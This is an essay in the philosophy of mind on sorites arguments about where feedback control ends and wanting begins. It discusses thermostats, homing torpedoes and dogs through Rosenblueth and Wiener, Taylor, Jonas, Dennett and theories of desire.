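# Sorites arguments against a sharp line between feedback control and wanting

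## What the argument says and what it would prove

A thermostat keeps a room near 20 °C by switching a heater on when the room cools and off when it warms. A hungry dog noses around the kitchen for food. Both tend to correct a shortfall, yet nearly everyone would say that the dog wants food and that the thermostat literally wants nothing. The sorites argument about wanting starts from this contrast. If we add one small part to the thermostat, such as a memory that holds its last temperature reading, it would be odd to claim that this part turned a device that wants nothing into one that wants something. We can keep adding parts just as small until the machine does whatever the dog does when it is hungry. If no single addition introduced wanting, the finished machine apparently wants nothing, and neither does a dog that matches it in every way that matters. Almost nobody accepts that about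 dogs, so something in the reasoning has gone wrong, and philosophers disagree about what.

Sorites arguments take their name from *soros*, Greek for "heap". The original puzzle, usually credited to Eubulides in the fourth century BC, is about grains of wheat. One grain does not make a heap, and adding one grain never turns a non-heap into a heap, so a million grains do not make a heap. Words such as "bald", "tall" and "old" give rise to the same puzzle because their boundaries are unclear. "Wants" looks like another such word, though grains of wheat are all alike and the parts of a machine are not, a difference that will matter later. It is also unclear what the argument would prove about a line between feedback control and wanting. It might prove that there is no line, that there is one but nobody can know where it is, or, much more weakly, that nobody can name a step as the line.

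### Feedback and the set point

In feedback control a system measures its distance from a target state and acts to reduce it. Engineers call the target value the set point. If the set point is 20 °C and the sensor reads 18.5 °C, the error is 1.5 degrees:

error = set point − measured value

The feedback is negative because the controller's output works against the error. A basic thermostat turns the heat fully on when the error is positive and off when it is negative, usually with a band around the set point (on at 19 °C, off at 21 °C) so that the heater does not keep switching on and off. A slightly better controller makes the heat proportional to the error. A still better one also adds up past errors, so that a room which has stayed a little cold for an hour gradually gets more heat. These refinements are modest, and the running total of past errors is already a rudimentary memory.

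In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow described negative feedback as the control of an object's behaviour by its margin of error relative to a fairly specific goal, and proposed that all purposeful behaviour requires it. On this view, feedback is necessary for purpose, but it does not follow that everything with negative feedback has a purpose, still less a desire.

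The dog is partly a feedback system too. *Parallels and Overlap*, a review of research on appetite and the brain chemical dopamine, traces motivated behaviour to homeostasis, the body's regulation of its own internal state, such as its reserves of fluid and energy. Researchers used to treat the brain processes behind this regulation as separate from those behind reward, but the review finds many overlapping pathways. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* offers a formal theory that joins the two. It suggests that homeostasis can explain a significant proportion of motivated behaviour in animals, but it restricts the theory to rewards with a regulatory system behind them, which leaves out social rewards and the appeal of novelty. A dog greeting its owner at the door, for example, is not obviously correcting a deficit. The thermostat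 and the dog therefore share a mechanism, which makes it easy to imagine a series of intermediate cases between them, but sharing it does not make the dog merely a thermostat.

### What it takes to want something

Whether a thermostat could want anything depends on what wanting is, and theories differ. In *Desire*, Schroeder (2006) sorts the main naturalistic theories by the feature of desire they treat as essential: its role in causing action, its tie to pleasure, or its role in learning from reward.

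The action-based theory of desire is the most widely held, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009). In its simplest form, to desire an outcome is to be disposed to act to bring it about. Philosophers state the theory for organisms, but if it also covers machines, the thermostat counts as desiring a room temperature of 20 °C, because it is disposed to do what brings the room to that temperature. Critics reply that the simple form counts too many dispositions as desires, even in people. For example, a woman who tends to stutter is disposed to act so as to stutter, but she has no desire to.

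The usual repair adds belief, so that to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes likely to bring it about. Pettit (1998), in *Desire*, observes that such an account identifies desire by its role alongside belief in producing action, and not by any feeling. A thermostat can then have a desire only if it has beliefs. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, was willing to say that it does. His *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) allows the device three possible beliefs (that the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He considers such an ascription legitimate when it expresses the same information about a machine as it does about a person. He treats its usefulness as a separate question, and concedes that people can understand thermostats perfectly well without it. Even with these three beliefs, a thermostat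 fits the definition poorly, because a device that can only switch a heater has very little it could try, whereas a dog that finds the kitchen door shut may try the garden.

Some philosophers hold that a desire is a state whose function is to produce action, whether or not it does so on a given occasion. The thermostat's setting has roughly this kind of function, but one assigned by a designer. A theorist who insists on biological function will deny that the thermostat has desires, and will presumably have to say the same of every other machine in the series.

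The other two families of theories are stricter. On a pleasure-based theory, to desire an outcome is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be the case and displeasure when it seems not to be. An ordinary thermostat has no such disposition. On a reward-based theory, a creature desires an outcome if it uses representations of that outcome to drive a certain kind of learning. An ordinary thermostat does not meet this condition either, because its rule never changes. A heating controller that revised its own rule in response to results might meet it even if it felt nothing, because this theory allows desires in a creature that can neither feel nor move.

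These theories can disagree even about real animals, which are far from the thermostat's end of the series. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, describes experiments in which his group destroyed nearly all the dopamine in rats' brains. The rats lost all "wanting" to eat, in Berridge's technical sense of the motivational pull of a reward, but their facial reactions to sweet tastes stayed normal. Conversely, stimulating the dopamine system with an electrode produced intense "wanting" to eat but did not increase "liking". If the facial reactions are a fair sign of pleasure, a pleasure-based theorist has much stronger grounds than an action-based theorist for saying that the rat without dopamine still desires sugar.

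On holistic theories, to have a desire is to have enough of a long list of typical features. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire, "enough" is often a somewhat vague requirement. A holist should therefore expect borderline cases, to which "wants" neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. Theories that rest on one feature seem better placed to supply a sharp line, but they supply one only if that feature begins abruptly. If wanting begins where reward-based learning begins, for instance, and learning begins gradually, the question of where to draw the line remains.

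### The argument in three forms

Suppose the series has 1,000 members, with the thermostat as system 1 and the dog as system 1,000. The number is arbitrary. Three versions of the argument set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) carry over to "wants". The conditional form is a chain:

- System 1 wants nothing.
- If system 1 wants nothing, then system 2 wants nothing.
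- If system 2 wants nothing, then system 3 wants nothing.
- And so on, up to: if system 999 wants nothing, then system 1,000 wants nothing.
- Therefore system 1,000, the dog, wants nothing.

The argument uses only one rule of inference, modus ponens (from "P" and "if P then Q", infer "Q"), and applies it 999 times. Anyone who accepts the logic but rejects the conclusion has to reject at least one premise. The first premise is hard to give up, and each of the 999 conditionals looks harmless on its own.

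The inductive form replaces the chain with a single general statement. Write W(n) for "system n wants something" and ¬ for "not":

- ¬W(1).
- For every n below 1,000, if ¬W(n) then ¬W(n+1).
- Therefore, for every n up to 1,000, ¬W(n).

The general statement in the middle, called the tolerance premise, is that one small step never makes the difference between not wanting and wanting. "Tolerance" is the philosopher Crispin Wright's term for the way a vague word seems to keep applying despite very small differences.

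The line-drawing form leaves the tolerance premise out and uses only the two ends:

- ¬W(1).
- Not every system in the series wants nothing, since the dog wants food.
- Therefore there is some n such that ¬W(n) and W(n+1).

If any systems in the series want something, one of them has the lowest number. That system is not system 1, so the system just before it wants nothing, and wanting starts between the two. The everyday verdicts on thermostats and dogs are therefore enough to imply the line that the tolerance premise rules out.

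Delia Graff Fara, then publishing as Delia Graff, treats the paradox in *Shifting Sands* (Graff 2000) as four claims that are each plausible alone but cannot all be true. For wanting, they would be that the thermostat wants nothing, that the dog wants something, that a series of small steps connects them, and that no such step makes the difference. Like most philosophers, she rejects the last claim, the tolerance premise. She then asks whether it is true that there is a sharp boundary, why nobody can say which step violates the premise, and why the premise seemed so attractive. A reply can answer one of these questions well without addressing the others.

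### When the series is a genuine sorites

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the paradox, a sorites argument needs an ordered series, small steps, and agreement about the cases at each end. All three are easy to establish for "tall", but each takes some work for "wants".

The series has to be ordered along a dimension that determines whether the word applies, as height does for "tall". There is no agreed dimension of this sort for wanting, and complexity alone does not work. Cars are more complex than thermostats, as McCarthy notes, yet it is hard to ascribe beliefs or goals to a car. A series that only added parts could reach something as complex as a dog without getting any closer to wanting.

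The steps must also be small, and in popular versions of the argument they often aren't. Adding a loop, then a memory, then a learning rule takes three large steps, so someone can reasonably say that wanting starts with the learning rule. To challenge that answer, the argument has to introduce learning gradually, for example with a controller that changes its rule very slightly after each success, then one that changes it slightly more.

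The steps between thermostat and dog have to be small in whatever respect bears on wanting. Physically small steps may not be, since cutting a single wire can break a feedback loop. In Graff's example, it seems absurd that one coffee ground more or less could decide whether Smith has enough to brew coffee. But if he needs the grounds to tip a finely calibrated balance, the claim that one ground never matters has no appeal. Whether the steps are small enough therefore depends on what wanting is, which is itself in dispute.

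The argument needs a series in which "wants" clearly doesn't apply at one end and clearly applies at the other. Some philosophers would dispute one of these verdicts. McCarthy holds that a thermostat already has a goal. Galen Strawson holds that desire requires consciousness, so he wouldn't accept that a machine wants something merely because it does what a dog does. Putting a real dog at the top of the series helps meet Strawson's objection, but it makes the last steps harder to picture because they have to pass from circuits to living tissue. The argument can persuade only people who accept the ordinary verdict on both ends.

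### Three conclusions, and which one concerns a line

The argument also runs downwards. The dog wants something, and if system 1,000 wants something, so does system 999. Repeating this step leads to the conclusion that the thermostat wants something. The step needs no new premise, because "if system n wants nothing, then system n+1 wants nothing" is equivalent in ordinary logic to "if system n+1 wants something, then system n wants something". The same tolerance premise therefore leads to the conclusion that dogs want nothing if we start from the thermostat, or that thermostats want something if we start from the dog. Alone, it supports neither conclusion over the other. A writer who uses it to deny that animals have desires, or to attribute desires to a heating system, has already chosen the starting point for other reasons, and the conclusion depends on those reasons.

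The argument could have any of three conclusions: that nothing in the series wants anything, that everything in it does, or that no step is where wanting starts. Accepting either of the first two means giving up an ordinary verdict to save the tolerance premise. Neither has much to do with a line between feedback control and wanting, because each leaves one side of the line empty. Only the third counts against a sharp line. On that conclusion, the thermostat wants nothing and the dog wants food, but the change doesn't happen at any one step.

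By the line-drawing form, however, the two ordinary verdicts imply that some step marks the line. Someone who accepts both verdicts and still says that no step does must either change the logic or mean something weaker, such as that nobody could know which step it is, or that we can't truly say of any particular step that it is the one.

There are three standard replies. Epistemicists accept the verdicts at both ends of the series and keep ordinary logic, but deny the tolerance premise. They hold that wanting starts at an exact step which nobody can know. Supervaluationists count a vague statement as true only if it is true on every acceptable way of making its words exact. They also deny the tolerance premise and accept that wanting starts at some step, but they don't count "wanting starts here" as true of any particular step. Degree theorists allow statements to be true to a degree between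 0 and 1. They typically grant that each conditional in the chain is at least very nearly true, but deny that the chain establishes its conclusion.

All three replies allow for a difference between the thermostat and the dog. Arguing that two things do not really differ because no sharp line divides them is the continuum fallacy. Jockeys are shorter than basketball players even though no sharp line divides short men from tall ones. Wright points out, and Graff takes up the point, that vague words seem always to tolerate small changes but do not always tolerate large ones. Graff also observes that a chain of similarities can connect any two dissimilar things, so if such a chain were enough to erase a difference, no differences would be left. A dog learns where its food is kept, goes round obstacles to reach it, and gives every sign of enjoying it. An ordinary thermostat does none of this,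 however the dispute about the steps between them turns out. A plain difference between the ends is also no evidence of a discoverable boundary between them, since all three replies are compatible with that difference.

### Vague desires and vague cases of desiring

The content of a desire can also be vague, which is easy to confuse with the vagueness at issue here. Suppose Smith wants to make some coffee. A teaspoonful would not satisfy him and a potful would, and it is hard to believe that a single drop marks the change. It is vague how much coffee would satisfy Smith's desire, though it may be perfectly clear that he has the desire.

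Graff separates vagueness about whether someone has a purpose from vagueness about what would fulfill it. Graff stipulates that something becomes one of Smith's purposes* (with an asterisk) exactly when he types into his electronic diary that he intends to do it, and stops being one exactly when he types that he no longer does. This makes it precise whether Smith has a given purpose*, but if he has typed that he intends to make some coffee, the puzzle about how much coffee is enough remains. The vagueness of a desire can also be independent of the words used to report it. Graff suggests that Pierre's desire for some champagne is vague because there is no exact amount that would satisfy it, and that this would hold even if "some" and "champagne" were perfectly precise words.

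She grants that "purpose" without the asterisk is vague too, since there may be no clear point at which saving gorillas from extinction becomes one of a person's purposes. The sorites argument about wanting concerns this second sort of vagueness, over whether a desire is present at all, which is independent of vagueness about what would satisfy it. The lack of an exact satisfaction point casts no doubt on whether the dog desires food, and a set point exact to a tenth of a degree doesn't show that the thermostat wants the room to be at that temperature.

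An engineer could copy the diary trick and stipulate that a machine wants* whatever its stored set point specifies. Wanting* would then have a sharp boundary, and the thermostat would fall inside it. But the stipulation would only define a new word, without settling whether the thermostat wants anything.

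## The homing torpedo and a definition of purpose that admits it is vague

Rosenblueth and colleagues made a similar stipulation in their 1943 paper. They conceded that their definition of the everyday word "purposeful" was vague, then gave "teleological" a narrower meaning that a machine could plainly satisfy. Their example of a purposeful machine is a torpedo that steers itself towards its target. It is a natural next case after the thermostat, since both correct errors but the torpedo's target can move. Few people would say that the torpedo literally wants to hit the ship, although it is easy to say that it's trying to.

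The torpedo example came out of the work of Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow. According to *The Engineering of Purpose*, a short history of feedback devices, the mathematician Wiener and the engineer Bigelow had developed feedback systems for aiming anti-aircraft guns during the Second World War. Rosenblueth was a physiologist who had studied how the body regulates itself. The three concluded that a machine could behave like a human operator only if it was goal-directed, and that being goal-directed required negative feedback.

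### Four divisions and a scale

Rosenblueth and colleagues define behaviour broadly, as any change in an object with respect to its surroundings. To study it, an observer notes what happens to the object and what the object then does to its surroundings, and ignores what the object is made of and how its parts fit together. They call the study of the parts functional analysis and treat it as a separate method.

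They then make four divisions. Behaviour is active if the object supplies the energy for it, and otherwise passive. Active behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". A goal here is a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event. Purposeful behaviour involves feedback if signals from the goal alter the behaviour while it is under way, and feedback behaviour is predictive if the object responds to where the goal will be.

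Predictions differ in order, depending on how much the object has to foresee. A cat chasing a mouse needs to foresee only the mouse's path. Someone throwing a stone at a moving target also has to foresee the stone's path, and shooting with a bow or a sling requires prediction of a still higher order.

| Example | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Soaring bird | Passive | The energy stays outside the bird |
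| Roulette wheel | Not purposeful | Its makers designed it to have no goal |
| Clock | Not purposeful | It moves in an orderly way but towards no final condition |
| Gun | Not purposeful in itself | Someone can fire it at random |
| Striking snake | Purposeful, without feedback | The strike is too fast for the snake to correct |
| Homing torpedo | Purposeful, with feedback | Its mechanism seeks the target |
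| Amoeba | Feedback, not predictive | It only follows the source it reacts to |
| Bloodhound on a trail | Feedback, not predictive | Scent gives it information about space but not time |
| Cat chasing a mouse | First-order prediction | It runs to where the mouse will be |

*Organisms as Agents* (Nahas 2025), a thesis on how biologists and philosophers have compared organisms with machines, lists thermostats alongside torpedoes as examples of the feedback class. In this scheme, a torpedo that predicts its target's path would rank above a thermostat, but one that simply turns towards the target would rank with the thermostat and the amoeba.

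The paper puts the snake among purposeful things without feedback, yet it also proposes that all purposeful behaviour requires negative feedback. Nahas suggests that the authors use "feedback" in two ways. The snake needs a signal from the frog to start its strike, but a signal goes on correcting the movement only in the class that the paper describes as having feedback.

### Why they kept a vague concept

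The vagueness comes from the phrase "may be interpreted". With enough imagination, we can interpret almost anything as directed at a goal, and Rosenblueth and colleagues acknowledge that this might make the distinction look useless. They call their definition "relatively vague, and hence operationally largely meaningless", but they keep the concept of purpose because they think it clearly applies in one case, voluntary action.

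When we decide to drink from a glass of water, they argue, we choose the purpose and the movements follow automatically, without our commanding certain muscles to contract by certain amounts in a certain order. They therefore regard the purpose of a voluntary act as a physiological fact, not a matter of interpretation. Physiologists had made so little progress in understanding voluntary movement, they argue, because stimulating the motor areas of the brain sets off the outgoing pathways to the muscles without setting off a purpose.

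This is a reasonable defence of a vague word, but a clear case at one end doesn't settle whether a torpedo has a purpose. The argument also relies on our knowledge of our own voluntary acts, which comes partly from being aware of them, whereas the official definition mentions only what an outside observer could see.

Another of their examples shows the difference. A machine steering towards a moving light turns too far. The light then pulls it back more strongly, so it turns too far the other way, and the swings grow until it misses. This happens when engineers fail to damp a feedback system properly. Patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement, do something very similar when they carry a glass of water to their mouths. The hand swings more and more widely until the water spills. The authors found the likeness so vivid that they proposed that the cerebellum's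 main function is to control feedback in purposeful movement.

The comparison works well as a hypothesis about the mechanism of movement. But we know the patient wants the water throughout, even when every attempt fails, because we can ask. The machine's growing swings alone give us no comparable reason to think it wants to reach the light.

The term "teleological" avoids much of this trouble. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" reserves it for purposeful behaviour controlled by negative feedback. This makes the term more precise, as the paper claims, but, like "wanting*", it leaves open whether the torpedo wants anything.

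### Taylor's objections

In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), Richard Taylor, a philosopher at Brown University, argues that the definitions are far too broad. He points out that even a still object "behaves", on the 1943 definition, if the things around it are moving. He also notes that the 1943 paper never defines "correlation". In the ordinary sense, he says, two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relationship. On that reading, almost anything would seem to reach a goal. A boiler that explodes and lands in the neighbour's garden has supplied its own energy and ended up in a definite spatial relation to the garden, so only the vague clause about interpretation excludes it from the purposeful class.

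Taylor also doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate process without tacitly relying on human purposes. We say the torpedo's goal is the ship because we know what torpedoes are for. If it ends up hitting a rock instead, we need some reason to call that a failure. The feedback theorist can partly answer that the torpedo would have turned if the ship had turned, but would not have followed the rock. That helps with torpedoes, but it doesn't explain why correcting for something should amount to having a purpose.

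Rosenblueth and Wiener (1950), in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, replied that Taylor seemed to object to almost everything in their paper, including their use of "vague" as opposed to "general". The distinction matters here because a sorites argument needs vagueness. A word is general if it covers many different things, and vague if it has borderline cases. "Animal" covers both whales and wasps without being vague about either. Similarly, applying "purposeful" to both a torpedo and a cat would show only that the word is general. But the phrase "may be interpreted" makes the definition of purpose very vague.

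In one respect the reply made the class of purposeful behaviour larger. As Nahas notes, it now included passive behaviour, such as the movement of a compass needle or a weighted roulette wheel. The 1943 paper had used the roulette wheel as its example of a machine built to have no purpose. Suppose we start with a fair wheel and add lead to one side a milligram at a time, until it always stops at the same number. It would be odd to say that a particular milligram gave the wheel a purpose. This is a sorites series for "purposeful" in the reply's sense, but we wouldn't say that the wheel at the end wants to stop at that number. So "purposeful" can be vague even in a series where the question of wanting never comes up.

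They had also complained that Taylor offered no account of purpose of his own. He accepted the complaint and, in a rejoinder, gave an account that makes purpose depend on the agent's desires and beliefs, neither of which has to be conscious. Taylor says that a man whose chair collapses under him had believed it would hold him, even if he had never thought about it. This account excludes the exploding boiler and the compass needle, but it doesn't help much in finding where wanting begins, because it explains purpose in terms of desire. Allowing unconscious beliefs also makes the boundary harder to defend. Someone could say that the torpedo tacitly believes the ship is to port, and Taylor would need a further reason to disagree.

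Later theorists tried to exclude the unwanted cases without mentioning desire. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, examines the proposal that a goal-directed system is one that can reach its goal from different starting points and corrects for disturbances along the way. A marble in a bowl does both, and so does a pendulum. The philosopher Ernest Nagel added the condition that independent variables must govern the system. On one reading, this means at least two separate forces must restore the system to its goal, as the kidneys and muscles do when they regulate the water in a mammal's blood. Bedau's counterexample is a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath. Gravity and magnetism both pull the bob back, but Bedau says that adding a magnet does not give a pendulum a goal.

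Bedau is judging one particular device here, though the remark sounds like the tolerance premise. We can check that judgment by considering the finished pendulum. The tolerance premise is the far stronger claim that no small addition to any system ever makes a difference, and the pendulum is not evidence for it.

### The car that follows a man

The best-known example in the 1950 reply is a car following a man along a road to run him down. Rosenblueth and Wiener ask what important difference it would make to our analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical sense organs and controls steered it instead of a human driver, and they expect the answer to be none. They also insist that we should be able to recognise purpose from the nature of the act, without studying or speculating about the thing that performs it.

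If both cars follow every turn the man makes, the same description of their movements will fit both, and a pedestrian deciding which way to jump can reasonably ignore who or what is driving. But the description fits both because the example leaves out everything inside the cars, where any difference in wanting would have to be. The example shows that an account of pursuit need not mention a driver's desires, but it doesn't settle whether the second car has any.

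Even the car with a driver is a poor example of a machine that wants something, because the driver wants to hit the man and nobody thinks the car does. If the mechanism takes over the steering, the car can move exactly as before, but the only thing that clearly wanted anything is gone. To show that the automatic car wants to hit him, one would have to show that the mechanism does what the driver's desire did, not just what the driver's hands did. Someone who holds the action-based theory of desire may think this is possible. But the driver's desire would also have led to other actions, such as getting out and continuing on foot when the man ran into a building.

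### A machine with nothing at stake

The philosopher Hans Jonas made a different objection in 1953, which Nahas reconstructs through the case of a pilot steering a ship. The purpose belongs to the pilot, however many instruments the pilot uses, and we don't suppose that pilot and ship form a single purposeful thing. If a feedback mechanism replaces the pilot, then on the 1943 account, the purpose must belong to the sensors, the steering gear and the connections between them, taken together. Jonas thinks this confuses serving a purpose with carrying one out.

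He adds that feedback doesn't fully describe even the human pilot. Keeping the ship on course is a means to some further end. If the pilot is only following orders, the end is the commander's, and we can ask the same question about the commander. For Jonas the questions stop only when we reach what someone ultimately cares about. In his later work he traces this concern back to the need of all living things to keep doing something in order to go on existing. An animal that stops taking in food and oxygen dies, whereas a torpedo can lie in a store for years without doing anything to remain a torpedo, and is destroyed when it reaches its goal.

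The explosion can't settle the matter, since people sometimes knowingly die for what they want. Jonas's more important point is that nothing goes well or badly for the torpedo. If he is right, no improvement to its guidance would bring it closer to wanting, because guidance is the wrong kind of thing to add. This is an objection to the series, not to the tolerance premise. A series that met it would have to add self-maintenance gradually, perhaps starting with a machine that recharges its own battery, then one that also replaces a worn bearing.

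Self-maintenance is also a doubtful mark of wanting. Amoebas and oak trees keep themselves alive, and many people who are sure that a dog wants its dinner would hesitate to say that an oak wants anything. Self-maintenance could at most be one requirement for wanting. Jonas's case for it rests partly on our own experience of being alive, which he thinks is where our understanding of purpose in other organisms begins. Rosenblueth and his colleagues also began with our awareness of our own actions, but they then looked for the same outward pattern in machines. Jonas thought that the pattern left out what mattered if there was no living creature behind it.

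### Which line, if any, is the line

The 1943 classification contains many dividing lines, most of them easier to find than a boundary for "wants". An engineer can usually establish whether signals from a target alter a torpedo's course after launch. The concept of feedback is still somewhat unclear, and Wimsatt (1970), in *Some Problems with the Concept of ‘Feedback’*, observed that both the cyberneticists and their critics had largely accepted it on intuition. But even if we knew exactly which systems had feedback, we would still have to ask whether feedback, prediction or something else makes a system want things. Rosenblueth and colleagues do not claim that any of their divisions answers this question. They say that each one picks out a feature arbitrarily and that many other classifications are available, such as by whether output is proportional to input.

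Nahas describes an earlier dispute about which feature mattered for purpose, held in the years around 1916 among philosophers and psychologists, some of whom had taught Wiener at Harvard. Edwin Holt thought that responding to a specific feature of the environment was enough. Howard Warren required anticipation. In *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation*, Perry provisionally defined a purposive action as one determined by its agreement with what the agent expects. In his work of this period he also argued that purpose in the full sense required learning, because an animal that tries one action after another until one works has selected that action as a means to an end, while an animal that merely restores an equilibrium has not.

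A homing torpedo that doesn't predict is purposeful by Holt's test but not by the other two. All three men could have agreed about exactly what the torpedo did and how it worked, and still disagreed about which property "purposeful" should refer to, so measuring the torpedo more carefully would not have resolved their dispute. This differs from the ignorance epistemicists have in mind, in which a word already has an exact boundary that we can't find.

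Holt even named a step at which movement becomes behaviour. He imagined a swimming creature with a light-sensitive spot on one side and a fin on the other. When light strikes the spot, the fin flaps and the creature turns in a circle. With a second spot and fin, placed the other way round, it swims towards the light. Holt held that only the second creature behaves. The change adds just two parts, but it takes the creature from circling to steering, so anyone who rejects Holt's line needs a better reason than the size of the change. One could make the change gradual by starting with a second fin too weak to have much effect and slowly strengthening it. At some stage the creature's circles would start to drift towards the light, and Holt's step would become much harder to place.

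The orders of prediction already form a scale. Rosenblueth and colleagues thought that rats and dogs probably could not manage the third or fourth order, that humans might reach quite high ones, and that this might be part of what separates human behaviour from that of other mammals. The orders are whole numbers, but a system can also predict better or worse within an order. A torpedo could aim one, ten or a hundred metres ahead of the ship, and could be right more or less often.

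The paper's own examples count against reading such a scale as a measure of how close a system has come to wanting. A bloodhound on a trail does no predicting, because the scent shows where the quarry has been and not where it is going. A torpedo that aims ahead of its target would therefore rank above the bloodhound, though most of us would say that the bloodhound is the one that wants to find something.

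## Dennett's thermostat, improved one part at a time

In *True Believers* (1981), the American philosopher of mind Daniel Dennett takes an ordinary thermostat and gives it more ways to sense the room and more ways to respond to the cold. These changes differ from improvements to a torpedo's steering, which engineers could continue forever without giving anyone much reason to say that the torpedo wants the ship. Dennett finds "no magic moment" in the transition from the simple thermostat to a system that really represents the world around it, and his series ends with human beings. This sounds much like the sorites argument about wanting, but Dennett's subject is mainly belief, and he doesn't accept that the simple thermostat has no beliefs.

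### Predicting a system from what it ought to want

Dennett's account of belief and desire rests on a method of prediction that he calls the intentional stance. We can predict some things from their physical make-up, as a cook predicts what will happen to a pot left on the burner. To predict when an alarm clock will ring, it is easier to assume that it works as designed and check the time it is set for. With people we usually take the intentional stance, which means treating them as rational, working out what they ought to believe and want in their position, and expecting them to act accordingly. Suppose we overhear a telephone call in which Mrs Gardner learns that the caller is bringing the boss home to dinner within the hour, and she asks the caller to bring a bottle of wine. We can predict that a car will soon stop outside and two people will get out, one with a bottle. A physicist working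 from particles would need an enormous calculation to predict the same thing.

Dennett calls anything that we can predict reliably and in quantity by this method an intentional system, and he holds that being one is all there is to having beliefs and desires. The definition risks including everything. He points out that a lectern behaves exactly like a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. He excludes the lectern because we learn nothing new from the method. We already knew that the lectern would stay put, and we chose its belief and desire to fit.

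The thermostat does slightly better, because a householder who knows nothing about its workings can predict that it will turn the boiler off once it "believes" the room is warm enough. An engineer doesn't need to talk this way, but Dennett thinks it would be intolerable if the same device had beliefs from the householder's point of view and none from the engineer's. He says we can choose whether to make predictions by attributing beliefs, but how well this would work is an objective fact. He imagines Martians who can predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers from physics alone. They would still miss something real if they didn't see that countless other movements would have placed the same order for shares. This is a good defence of the stockbroker's beliefs, but a weaker one of the thermostat's, because the thermostat has only one way of controlling the boiler.

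### An eye, an ear and some geography

Dennett first grants the thermostat about half a dozen beliefs and fewer desires, then decides that even this is too generous, because the device has no concept of heat or of a boiler. He replaces the words with letters, so the thermostat can believe that the A is too F or too G, and that if it wants the A to be more F it should do K. The letters are appropriate because only the heat sensor and the boiler connect the control mechanism with heat. With a different sensor and output, the same mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train.

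His additions make these attachments richer. The first is an eye that can pick out people huddled and shivering in the room. A mechanism that uses shivering as evidence is much harder to transfer to a train, because shivering is not evidence of speed. Dennett says that a general-purpose eye, rather than a shiver detector, would also make the inside of the device vastly more complicated. He then adds an ear, so that people can tell the device how cold it is, and some facts about geography, so that it can conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. Its state can now depend on inference as well as on a direct reading.

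The remaining additions expand what the device can do. It chooses the boiler fuel, buys it from the cheapest and most reliable dealer, and checks the weather stripping around the doors and windows. A state that once only closed a switch now combines with other states to contribute to several decisions.

Each addition reduces the number of other jobs the device could do. The bare mechanism could control almost anything that can be too high or too low. With an eye that detects shivering, it might still run a heated swimming pool. Once it also buys boiler fuel and inspects the weather stripping, it is hard to think of any use for it except heating a building. Its internal states have fewer and fewer equally good interpretations, until in practice only one is left. Dennett says that in principle more than one always remains, even for our own internal states. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined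 a Twin Earth that differs from ours only in ways we can't detect, such as the chemistry of what people there call water. Someone moved there overnight wouldn't notice, just as the simple thermostat can't detect that it has been moved to a water tank.

The passage explains well how a state can gradually become more specifically about heat and about this room, but its steps are not small. An eye is a huge addition, and Dennett himself observes that adding ten per cent more inputs, or ten per cent more words for a system to recognise, tends to increase its internal complexity by orders of magnitude. A series that looked smooth from outside could therefore contain enormous jumps inside, and someone looking for a line could draw it at one of them. Dennett's case against a magic moment depends less on the size of the steps than on their all being of one kind. Each adds to the connections the device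 already had between its states and the world.

In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, the philosopher Ruth Millikan (2021), who explains mental states by their biological functions, treats questions of design as more basic than the intentional stance. What natural selection or learning has selected a state for may be somewhat vague, but she thinks this vagueness is local and that most such states have fairly definite contents. If we extended this approach to artefacts, the other jobs a thermostat could do would matter much less, just as a key made for one door is the key to that door even if it happens to open three others.

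### From belief to desire

So far the section has asked what the thermostat's states are about, which mainly concerns belief. Wanting concerns the set point. When the reading doesn't match the room, the reading is wrong, but when the room doesn't match the set point, the device acts to change the room. The eye, the ear and the geography all improve the device's information about the room, but none gives it a new goal.

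The added parts make the thermostat's existing goal more definite. If someone holds a cup of hot tea against the sensor of a simple thermostat, the heating goes off even if the room is cold. A device that can also detect people shivering has evidence that the sensor is misleading and could keep the heating on. This makes it more reasonable to describe its goal as a warm room, and not just a warm sensor.

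A fault in McCarthy's own central heating suggests a more modest addition. It was too hot upstairs, and he considered whether one of the thermostats mistakenly "believed" that something was too cold, but neither did. He reports that a controller had "tried" to shut off the hot water but "couldn't", because a valve had stuck. He and his family turned the whole system off until the house cooled down. The system could physically have done the same, but nothing in it registered that its first attempt had failed. McCarthy imagined a better system that would know whether its actions had worked and adapt when they hadn't. Trying another way after a failure resembles what a hungry dog does at a closed door much more than knowing about Winnipeg does.

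Dennett's rule is to attribute to a system the desires it ought to have. For people, the basic list includes survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain. You don't need a further reason to want to be comfortable. We then add desires for whatever the system believes will serve the desires it already has. By this rule, the improved thermostat wants cheap fuel because it wants a warm room, but the natural explanation for its wanting a warm room is that its owner wants one. Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, attributes to Dennett the view that a machine has desires only because of what its owners want it for, and that animals have them only because of what evolution selected their features for. If that view is right, the owner's role doesn't disqualify the thermostat from having desires, but this won't persuade anyone who agrees with Jonas that guidance alone leaves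 nothing at stake for a machine.

The reward-based and pleasure-based theories of desire require more, and Dennett's additions include neither a learning rule nor a capacity to enjoy warmth. His series ends with human beings, who have both, but he gets there from household robots in a single sentence. Whatever these theories require has to appear somewhere in that gap. Dennett denies that there is a magic moment when representation begins, but it doesn't automatically follow that there is none for pleasure.

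Language is also part of the difference between the thermostat and us. Dennett asks how, without language, we could attribute to anyone a desire for a two-egg mushroom omelette, French bread and butter, and half a bottle of lightly chilled white Burgundy. A thermostat with an ear for reports about the cold would still be far from having a desire that specific. Dennett adds that words often make our desires look more exact than they were. If you ask for baked beans and the waiter asks how many, you may have to give a number you never had in mind.

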